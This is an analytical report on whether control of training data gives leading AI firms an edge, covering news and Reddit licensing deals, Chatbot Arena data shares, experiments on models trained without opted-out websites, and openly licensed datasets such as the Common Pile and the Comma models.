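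Several more publishers signed deals with AI companies in 2026. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). In November, Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan 2026). At the end of that month, Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the magazine group had signed a multi-year contract with Meta. Roger Lynch, Condé Nast's former chief executive, disclosed the deal.

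These contracts seldom shut out other buyers. Radsch reviewed the public information on such deals and found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". News Corp and Reddit have each sold to two rival buyers. A newcomer could approach the same sellers, but at the prices Meta and Google pay, data from News Corp and Reddit alone would cost up to $110 million a year. Only the prices paid by very large buyers are known, so a small developer might pay less, or the sellers might ignore it.

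A licence can favour one buyer even if none of its terms state this. After its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines, and for a time only Google could show new Reddit discussions in search results. Radsch adds that some contracts tie the data to the buyer's cloud service, or pay the publisher partly in AI tools and credits, which makes it costly to switch. Confidentiality clauses keep sellers from comparing terms. Peukert points to volume discounts, early access, and the cost of the lawyers and specialists who negotiate and audit each contract, which weighs more on a small firm.

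The market has also begun to move away from training. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training rights, whereas 40 to 50 percent now emphasise training. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real fall may be smaller. Buyers increasingly pay to fetch current articles when a chatbot answers a question. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first customer for a collective licence of this kind. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content appears in answers and whether the answers credit it (Deck, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). Google, however, was reportedly asking publishers for wider rights that include training (MediaPost, *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals*, 2026).

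Even a rich buyer can lose a licence. Quartz reported that Reddit had discussed ending Google's access to its data for training. Reddit's shares fell 21 percent after it released second-quarter results without announcing any new data deals, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). But Reddit does not depend on this income, so it can afford to hold out for a better price. In the third quarter it earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from all other sources, including data licences, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (2026).

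### Records of how people use AI products

Every conversation with a chatbot shows its developer what people ask for. If the user corrects or rates an answer, the developer also learns which answers people prefer. These records help in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to the tasks it will be used for, but a company without users has none of its own.

Firms keep most of these records private, but one public source, the model-ranking website Chatbot Arena, gives an idea of how unevenly they can be distributed. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the models' developers can collect the questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of contests its models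 had appeared in.

OpenAI received 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent. All 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open models received 8.9 percent. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit laboratories.

Singh and colleagues trace the imbalance to several practices:

- The site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34 percent of contests, compared with 3.3 percent for the start-up Reka.
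- Developers could test unreleased models in private. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.
- The site retired 89 percent of fully open models and 87.8 percent of open-weight ones, compared with 80 percent of proprietary ones.
- A developer that ran its own model saw every question sent to it. One whose model ran on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or request a fifth of the records.

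The team then tested how much the data helped by fine-tuning three copies of a small Cohere model, with data from the site making up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the examples. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of a Llama model on 500 hard questions taken from the site. The copy trained without the site's data won 23.5 percent of the time, and the other two won 42.7 and 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. Training on the site's data made the model much better at similar questions and slightly worse at the academic test. The improvement may be partly due to repeated questions, since 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 came back word for word in January.

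The website's operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It accused the study of leaving out models such as Llama and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent, though the study's figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to a similar 38.6 percent. Arena also objected that the 500 questions are a fixed test with an AI judge, so a gain there does not prove a gain in the live ranking. It said it shows the best models more often because visitors want to use them, and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for.

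Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several members of the research team work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Arena says that it ran nine private tests for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the charge of favouritism, but the same rules can still give a large firm more data, because it has more models to submit and so collects more questions. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets every developer test several variants and promises conversation data to those who do.

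Newcomers can submit models to Chatbot Arena and download the part of its data that the site publishes, including a set of 100,000 contests. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all of the data, which would remove the inequality in access on this one website.

It would not affect the conversations that firms collect through their own products. In January 2025 ChatGPT had 59.5 percent of the chatbot market, according to Abbott and Marar. If conversations follow market share, OpenAI was receiving more of them than all its competitors combined. No leading firm offers its full records for sale. A newcomer can attract its own users or train on a leading model's answers, which is known as distillation.

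### Commissioned work

Developers create some training data by paying doctors, lawyers and programmers to write sample answers, grade a model's answers or design tasks whose results a computer can check. They usually keep this data to themselves. For instance, the examples that Singh and colleagues mixed with the ranking's data came from a private Cohere collection that covers mathematics, code, instructions and several languages.

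A newcomer can't buy a rival's finished collection, but it can hire people with the same skills. Abbott and Marar describe a growing market of data brokers and other suppliers, including firms that sell synthetic data (text or images generated by a model). Contracts for expert work are mostly confidential, so there is little public evidence of what it would cost to match the leading firms' collections. The obstacles are money and the skill to decide which tasks are worth commissioning.

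### Whether these holdings keep newcomers out

Radsch's working paper sorts data into four types: what a firm's own services produce, what it licenses, what it collects from the public web, and synthetic data. Radsch argues that these holdings should be judged together, because the advantage comes from having all four, with each making the others more useful.

Google is the main example. Its search engine attracts users, whose queries and clicks improve its products. Websites hesitate to refuse its crawlers because they need visitors from search. Its income pays for licensed data, which improves the models Google builds into search, and people's use of those models produces more data. Better models also generate better synthetic data. A start-up that obtains one type of data still lacks the rest of this cycle. A US court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, but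 Radsch objects that the remedies left the flow of data from search into AI mostly untouched.

Radsch explains how an advantage could grow, but does not measure how much any type of data improves a model, so the size of the advantage is not established. Radsch also grants that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as the contracts are not exclusive.

Abbott and Marar see data as a capital cost, like other things a company must buy before it can compete. They count a cost as a barrier to entry only if it hinders newcomers in a way that leaves consumers worse off than intervention would. Their main evidence is that newcomers kept arriving. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4, which had been far ahead a year earlier. OpenAI led the market even though Google had far more data about users. They also argue that having suitable data matters more than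 having a lot of it. For example, a face recognition system for a large American city would learn more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one race or gender.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Abbott and Marar write that GPT-4 learned entirely from public web data, but OpenAI's report on the model also mentions licensed data. The 16 laboratories included large established firms such as Google and Meta. Matching GPT-4 some 20 months after its release shows that others could reach an earlier standard, but the leaders had moved on by then.

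Their account best fits old web text, much of which is free, and commissioned work, which anyone with enough money can order. It also fits licensed archives as long as sellers deal with every buyer, though only for newcomers with tens of millions of dollars to spend. Google's book collection is also closer to a capital cost. It gives Google a head start, but a rival could build a smaller one, and using the books does not produce more of them.

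Radsch's account is more convincing for platform data and records of use, which their owners rarely sell and which grow as people use the service. OpenAI's history supports both sides. It built the most popular chatbot without owning a social network or a search engine, so platform data was not essential. But it now has the largest share of chatbot users, and a company founded today would start without those users' records.

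## How much worse is a model trained without the restricted data?

A small model trained only on pages whose owners have not opted out loses almost no general knowledge, though it does slightly worse on some medical questions. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference in test performance the data compliance gap. It compares a model trained on a whole web dataset with an otherwise identical model trained without the sites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers in January 2025. The gap depends on the test's subject, the model's size and the amount of training text.

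Both models are trained on FineWeb-Edu, which lacks private data, scanned books and pages that Common Crawl missed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far a newcomer trails a leading firm. The comparison overstates newcomers' disadvantage in one respect, because it removes old copies of closed pages that anyone can still download. It also can't measure what a developer will lose by missing everything those sites publish from now on.

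### Two ways to measure the gap

The direct method is to train two models from scratch, one with the restricted data and one without it. Fan and colleagues did this with models of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), training each on 100 billion tokens. This method measures the gap exactly but requires a full training run for every variant.

The method that needs less compute starts with a single model trained on permitted pages. Near the end of training, the team copies the model and continues training each copy on a slightly different mix of pages, with or without some of the restricted ones. During this last phase, called the cooldown, each adjustment to the model is smaller than the one before. The result is only an approximation, but it resembles what would happen if a developer licensed extra text late in a project.

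Excluding the opted-out sites removed 8 percent of the tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most documents. The overall mix of subjects barely changed, with slightly less news and science and slightly more text from personal blogs.

### General knowledge

The table shows how the models trained from scratch scored, in percent, on ten standard tests. The second column gives the score that random guessing would produce.

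| Test | Guessing | All pages | Opt-outs respected | News also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
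| LAMBADA | 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |

The model trained on data that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8 across ten tests, and the unrestricted model averaged 42.5. That lead comes from one test, Winogrande, in which a model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. The model with less data scored 5.3 points higher on it. Without Winogrande, the model that respected opt-outs averages 41.1 and the unrestricted model 41.4. The unrestricted model scored higher on five of the other nine tests, lower on two and the same on two. There is no obvious reason why training on fewer newspapers would help a model with Winogrande, so the 5.3-point lead is probably chance.

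For the third model, the team also removed the pages of 1,158 news publishers, another 4 percent of the tokens, to see what would happen if the whole industry opted out. With Winogrande excluded, this model averages 41.4, slightly better than the model that kept the news pages, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean nothing here. Each column comes from a single model, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the team repeated a run with the same data.

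Copying between websites may explain why so little changed. Fan and colleagues searched the dataset for documents that share a run of 50 words with a page on nytimes.com. These made up 0.354 percent of the full dataset and 0.267 percent after the removal. Many were blogs and other sites that had republished or quoted the newspaper's articles. For the health news site Medical Xpress, which itself republishes material from elsewhere, the share fell only from 0.702 to 0.637 percent. A site's robots.txt rules don't apply to copies of its articles on other sites. So the "compliant" model was still trained on some text whose publishers had opted out, and a model that avoided every copy might do worse.

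### Medicine, tables and false claims

Some narrower tests did show a loss. On Pinocchio, which sorts factual questions by type, the model trained without opted-out sites did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists and on false statements written to deceive a model. The team suspects that tables are common on the scientific and medical sites that opt out, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. But scores on questions about politics and about facts that change over time did not drop, even with all the news publishers removed.

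For the method that needed less compute, the team added back websites on news, medicine, or mathematics and science, one group at a time, from the 50 that had lost the most documents. The scores below come from a model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in total, with the restricted text mixed into the last 100 billion.

| Test | Permitted pages only | News added | Medicine added | Maths and science added |
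|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 61.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| Pinocchio, health and science | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Pinocchio, facts that change | 52.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Reuters-QA (news) | 65.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| SciQ (school science) | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only the medical text raised scores on both tests of its own subject, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the same addition changed those scores by −0.4 and +0.6, so the benefit on both tests appeared only in the longer run. But on the Pinocchio test as a whole, the gap was smaller in the longer run. It is therefore unclear whether more training makes restricted text more or less valuable.

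The medical text came from nine websites, including WebMD and the journals of the American Medical Association. It amounted to about 10 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion in the permitted dataset. If the benefit is real, a newcomer could get it by negotiating with a few publishers. It might not need agreements with all nine, because one of them, BioMed Central, publishes its articles under open licences that let anyone reuse them.

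### Why a small model can miss a real gap

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can retain only a fraction of its training data. If it can't retain the details of a newspaper article, removing the article does not make it worse. Larger models memorise more and do so faster, so the same removal could harm their performance more. Fan and colleagues call this a key limitation of their study, and add that their models were too weak for a proper test of mathematics and science, which often require reasoning.

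When scores are near the guessing rate, a small difference can also reflect a large loss of knowledge. The team wrote 1,000 questions about New York Times articles, each with four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. The unrestricted model got 28.9 percent right and the one that respected opt-outs got 27.5 percent. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is the share it knows plus a quarter of the remainder. By this formula, the unrestricted model knew 5.2 percent of the answers and the other knew 3.3 percent, which would be a loss of over a third. But with 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, which is the difference between the two models, so the second model may have lost nothing.

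GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, answered 89.8 percent of the same questions without seeing the articles. It may have worked out some answers by elimination, but it clearly has far more knowledge to lose. Training two models of that size, one with the restricted pages and one without, would answer the question much better than any of these tests, but it would cost far more.

### Apertus, a large model that respects opt-outs

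Apertus, a pair of fully open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, is the closest thing to a test at larger scale. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained each model on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The larger one took about 7,000 times as much computing as one of the 100-billion-token runs by Fan and colleagues, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

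In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain how the Apertus team applied opt-outs retroactively. The team ranked web domains by how much text each had supplied to FineWeb and FineWeb2, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. In January 2025, they checked every robots.txt file they could still reach for rules against AI crawlers. If a site refused these crawlers, the team deleted its pages from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024, including those made before the refusal. If a site had no file available, they treated its text as usable. Applying the opt-outs removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages.

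The table compares Apertus with other models before fine-tuning. OLMo 2 is an earlier family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Meta's Llama and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have open weights but private training data.

| Model | Language understanding, average of 6 tests | Factual knowledge, average of 7 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 |
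| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The small Apertus model performs comparably to models with private data. The choice of tests raises its average score on factual knowledge, because several of them cover many languages or regional knowledge. On MMLU in English, it scored 61.6, behind Llama at 63.4 and Qwen at 71.9.

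Apertus 70B is level with Llama on language understanding but far behind on facts. This could be because missing text matters more to large models, but other explanations are at least as likely. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, too low for this model, and they note that it improved on the smaller one less than usual. They also devoted about 40 percent of the training text to languages other than English. OLMo 2, whose training data is also public, did better on facts with less than half as many parameters, so a model doesn't need private data to beat Apertus 70B. To measure the effect of the opt-outs, one would have to train an otherwise identical model with the deleted pages included.

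After fine-tuning, the large Apertus model averaged 54.4 on tests of coding and mathematics, compared with 74.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the competing models, unlike Apertus, had been through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. A 20-point gap between models can therefore have little to do with the web pages in their training data.

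### What can replace the missing text

Better selection has made public text far more useful. To test this, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) took a published model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web and used a program trained to predict which pages improve a model. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* reports that better data cut the computing needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

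All of these datasets were public, so a newcomer can get this improvement without private documents. Losing 8 percent of the tokens looks minor next to a twelvefold gain. However, the leading firms can use the same datasets and may have better, secret selection methods. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

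Developers can also stretch a dataset by repeating pages, as the makers of Olmo 3 did with some of their best ones. But a developer who keeps only the very best text must repeat it dozens of times to train a large model. According to Patel and Han, this works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. Strict selection and heavy repetition therefore suit small models better than the largest ones.

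Synthetic text is the least certain substitute. Patel and Han say the leading laboratories use it widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a dataset without making the model worse. It should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. It is a poor replacement for news or medical research, because a model can't write facts it never learned.

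The need for substitutes will grow if training sets keep growing faster than the web. Epoch AI forecast that a typical training set would be as large as all the public text online by about 2028, according to the Nature feature of December 2024. Most newcomers are further from that limit than the leaders because they train on less text. But once public text runs out, companies with popular chatbots or social networks will still receive new text every day.

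So far, OpenAI's published figures show no slowdown. The company measured how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The acceleration came well after many large publishers had closed their sites to scrapers. It may reflect more computing, better algorithms or better data, and synthetic examples of code are also easy to check. Progress at predicting code doesn't guarantee the same progress with other text.

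### Data compared with computing power and algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, while computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

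This seems to conflict with Patel and Han, who found that data had contributed more than model design. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, because many estimates of algorithmic progress include better methods of selecting text, which Patel and Han count as data. Their models were also tiny, and none took more than 10¹⁹ operations to train, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. They argue that the main benefit of better model designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

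Exclusive access to web pages matters little in either account. A developer can copy a published algorithm or download a public dataset, but discovering unpublished methods takes skilled researchers and enough computing power for their experiments. Selecting text is a similar problem. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that AI systems could do much of this work by trying different datasets and testing the resulting models. If so, improvements in training data will also depend increasingly on who can afford the experiments.

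Training after pretraining can make a large difference to a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan points out that measures of pretraining leave out this later stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

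Reinforcement learning still needs data, since a model must have tasks to practise on and some way to grade its attempts. A leading firm's advantage in data is therefore more likely to lie in its commissioned tasks and records of use than in old copies of news sites. Open access to every restricted web page would not supply these tasks and records or pay for the computing. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 16 times as much computing as Apertus 70B, which itself used up to 4,096 processors at a national supercomputing centre.

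## Can open datasets take the place of a firm's private collection?

Open datasets can replace most of a leading firm's old web text, but they contain little that resembles its users' conversations, its platform data or its commissioned tasks. Even for ordinary text, dataset builders have to choose between size and legal safety. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens of web pages, many of them in copyright. The Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed English text, has about 460 billion tokens after filtering, judging by the file sizes in *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025).

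### Filtered web text and the takedown of Books3

Most large open datasets, including FineWeb and Dolma 3, contain text that their compilers copied without asking the owners. Publishing such text invites legal claims. For example, the research group EleutherAI assembled the Pile from 22 sources, including Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a rightsholder can send a notice to a website that hosts an infringing copy, and the website usually removes the copy because it could otherwise become liable. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, sent such a notice to the site that hosted Books3, and the site took the books down.

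People who had already downloaded Books3 kept their copies. The takedown notice also had no effect on firms that store similar books on private servers, since a rightsholder must know where a copy is before demanding its removal. If two developers train on the same books, the one that publishes its dataset is much easier to pursue. Kandpal and colleagues mention takedowns of the Pile as an example of how unlicensed text keeps developers from sharing their data.

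The owner of any article in FineWeb or Dolma 3 could object in the same way. Removing one site's pages would hardly affect a dataset of trillions of tokens. Even if every site that refuses AI crawlers demanded removal, the experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that a small model would lose little. A court ruling against the whole practice would be far more serious, because it would affect nearly all the text.

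### How the Common Pile's compilers chose their text

Kandpal and colleagues tried to avoid this risk by accepting only openly licensed text. This includes public-domain works and works under the Creative Commons licences CC BY, which requires users to credit the author, and CC BY-SA, which also requires them to put the same licence on adapted versions. Common software licences such as MIT also qualify, but licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not.

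The team found 30 suitable sources with 7.6 terabytes of text, which it rounds up to eight. The table lists the largest ones, together with four collections of library books. The last column shows how many times the team used each source in a training run of one trillion tokens.

| Source | Raw size (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 4,775 | 260 | 2 |
| US patents | 1,003 | 661 | 0.25 |
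| Wikis outside the Wikimedia Foundation | 438 | 14 | 4 |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 260 | 58 | 6 |
| Library books (four collections) | 244 | 137 | 0.25 or 1 |
| Open-access research papers (peS2o) | 188 | 183 | 6 |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 159 | 147 | 1 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 104 | 90 | 6 |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 91 | 57 | 6 |
| All 30 sources | 7,558 | 1,838 | |

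The collection contains much less useful prose than its headline size of eight terabytes. Almost two thirds of the raw data is program code, and the filters kept only about 5 percent of the code. More than a third of the filtered text is patents, whose wording is so repetitive and unlike normal English that the team trained on only a quarter of them.

Checking the licences took a lot of manual work because many licence labels on the internet are wrong. Licence laundering occurs when someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant, for instance by uploading another person's lecture to YouTube and marking it CC BY. Software that reads the label can't detect this. The team therefore admitted a source only if it was confident that the copyright holders themselves had supplied the licence information. Its checks varied by source:

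- For web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl crawls for Creative Commons markers. Many of the pages it found merely credited a free photograph, so it inspected the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept the 537 whose entire text had an open licence.
- For YouTube, it picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos with speech recognition software.
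- For code, it required every licence detected in a repository to be open.
- For wikis, it removed those that appeared to contain a lot of laundered text, such as collections of song lyrics.

It excluded some well-known sources altogether, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts.

As a precaution, the team also excluded text written by language models, although adding such text is a common way to enlarge a dataset. Some developers have put open licences on model-written text, but nobody has established whether they may do so if the model was trained on unlicensed works.

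Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may still contain some unsuitable text. A public-domain government report can quote a copyrighted book, and owners can change their licences after a dataset is complete. Credit is a harder problem because, although a dataset can list its authors, researchers are still working out how to trace a model's answer back to the documents that influenced it. An open licence also doesn't prove that the author had AI training in mind.

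### Other openly licensed collections

Other open datasets follow different licensing rules. KL3M, with 1.35 trillion tokens, is stricter than the Common Pile in excluding CC BY-SA text, and therefore Wikipedia, which leaves it with almost nothing but government documents. Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages and accepts roughly the same licences as the Common Pile, but it includes OpenAlex and does not record the licence of every document. The Open License Corpus, with 228 billion tokens, includes Hacker News discussions, which have no open licence.

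Openly licensed text is even scarcer in languages other than English. For *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) collected 154.56 billion tokens of German text from 41 sources. They began with the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus, but only 70 billion met their stricter standards for licensing and quality. They accepted without auditing the licence labels supplied by institutions they trusted, such as national libraries and universities, and they concede that some labels may be wrong. The collection includes material from YouTube Commons and OpenAlex.

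Nearly 80 percent of the German Commons comes from historical newspapers and public-domain literature, and about half a percent is scientific text. The largest newspaper archive runs from 1671 to 1994. The collection is therefore much better suited to teaching a model the German language than current facts.

Open collections of English books are similarly limited. The Common Pile's four library collections include more than 130,000 books that the Internet Archive scanned for research libraries, all published in the United States before 1929, and about as many from the Library of Congress. After filtering, the four collections hold about 34 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the roughly 4 trillion that Google's scanned books may contain. Libraries can publish more of their old books, but most modern ones are still under copyright.

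### How the datasets compare in quality

To compare datasets fairly, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. That is only a fraction of any of the datasets, so the comparison tests the quality of the text but shows little about whether there is enough of it. The scores are percentages.

| Dataset | ARC (school science) | MMLU (academic knowledge) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | PIQA (practical problems) |
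|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Openly licensed* | | | | |
| Common Pile | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 |
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 |
| *Unlicensed or mixed* | | | | |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 |
| OSCAR (lightly filtered web text) | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 |

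The Common Pile was the best of the openly licensed datasets on all seven tests, including the three not shown here. On academic subjects it was about as good as FineWeb, tying on ARC and scoring 0.4 points higher on MMLU, but both MMLU scores are close to the 25 percent that guessing would give. The Common Pile also contains some question-and-answer sets, which could help a model on tests. Without these, the MMLU score fell to 28.7, slightly below FineWeb's.

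FineWeb was better at everyday reasoning, leading by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues cite research which found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text from personal blogs and tutorials and on subjects such as hobbies and sport. The Common Pile has little text of this kind because hobby bloggers rarely think about licences, whereas researchers and programmers often publish under open ones.

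### The Comma models

The team also used the Common Pile to train two 7-billion-parameter Comma models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. It compared them with models of similar size, including Meta's first two Llama models, which were trained on unlicensed text.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval (programming) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
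| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Each Comma model has a higher average than the Llama model trained on the same number of tokens, but only because of two programming tests. Without those, Llama 1 averages 59.9 and the first Comma model 58.9, while Llama 2 averages 62.1 and the second Comma model 60.6. A developer who also uses unlicensed text can include the same code, so the programming scores don't show an advantage to using only licensed text. Avoiding unlicensed text therefore seems to lower the average of a model of this size on the other tests by a point or so, and its scores on everyday reasoning by much more.

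Qwen3 8B is 13.9 points ahead of the better Comma model. The licences can't explain most of that gap, because Qwen3 is even further ahead of Llama 2. Qwen3 was trained on 18 times as many tokens as either Comma or Llama 2, and developers had improved their methods considerably in the two years between Llama 2 and Qwen3. But anyone who wants to use only openly licensed text would have trouble finding that many tokens.

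### How far the supply stretches

Reaching even one trillion tokens required a lot of repetition. The team went through 19 of its 30 sources six times, because they were small or had done well in tests. These sources provided about 735 billion of the trillion tokens but contain only about 123 billion tokens of distinct text. For the second Comma model, the team went through the same mixture twice. Including the extra passes at the end of training, it trained that model on some documents up to 16 times.

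Extending the mixture to Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would require reading those 19 sources 216 times (6 × 36). A sensible developer would use more of the patents and other weak sources instead, but even repeating every source equally often would take 78 passes through the filtered text. Kandpal and colleagues expect diminishing returns from extreme repetition, but they had not reached the limit with 2 trillion tokens, since the second model's average was still 2.7 points higher than the first's.

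Merging the collections would not be enough either. Before filtering, the Common Pile, Common Corpus, KL3M, the Open License Corpus and the German Commons contain less than 6 trillion tokens in total, even without subtracting the overlap between them.

The supply is growing, though slowly by the standards of AI. About half of the Common Pile's raw text dates from 2020 or later, so the total has been doubling roughly every five years. At that pace, the filtered text would take about 30 years to reach 36 trillion tokens. This projection is crude because a change in the law or a large digitisation project could speed up growth.

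Openly licensed data can still be hard to obtain. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied 13 percent of the text for the first Comma model. In July 2024 it stopped posting full copies of its content to the Internet Archive and switched to separate downloads for logged-in users. Kandpal and colleagues found many older questions missing from the new files and had to recover them from the last official copy. Anyone may still reuse the answers, but Stack Exchange has no duty to make reuse convenient.

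A developer can build a small model on openly licensed text alone, particularly for science, law or programming, but a large general model also needs ordinary web pages.

### Fully open models and who pays for them

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took the second route with Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues released it on 20 November 2025 and announced an update, Olmo 3.1, three weeks later. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, and its training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens is about a sixth the size of Qwen3's. By the usual estimate, training it took on the order of 10²⁴ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases stayed under 10²⁶ operations, and a model close to that figure would have used about a hundred times as much computing as Olmo 3.

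In the Apertus team's tests of factual knowledge, Olmo 3's predecessor trailed the large Llama and Qwen models, which were trained on private data. But those models have more than twice as many parameters, so the gap is not necessarily due to their data.

Ai2's latest fully open release is meant to help researchers with modest computing power study how language models learn, not to catch up with the leaders. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They come with training code and intermediate versions.

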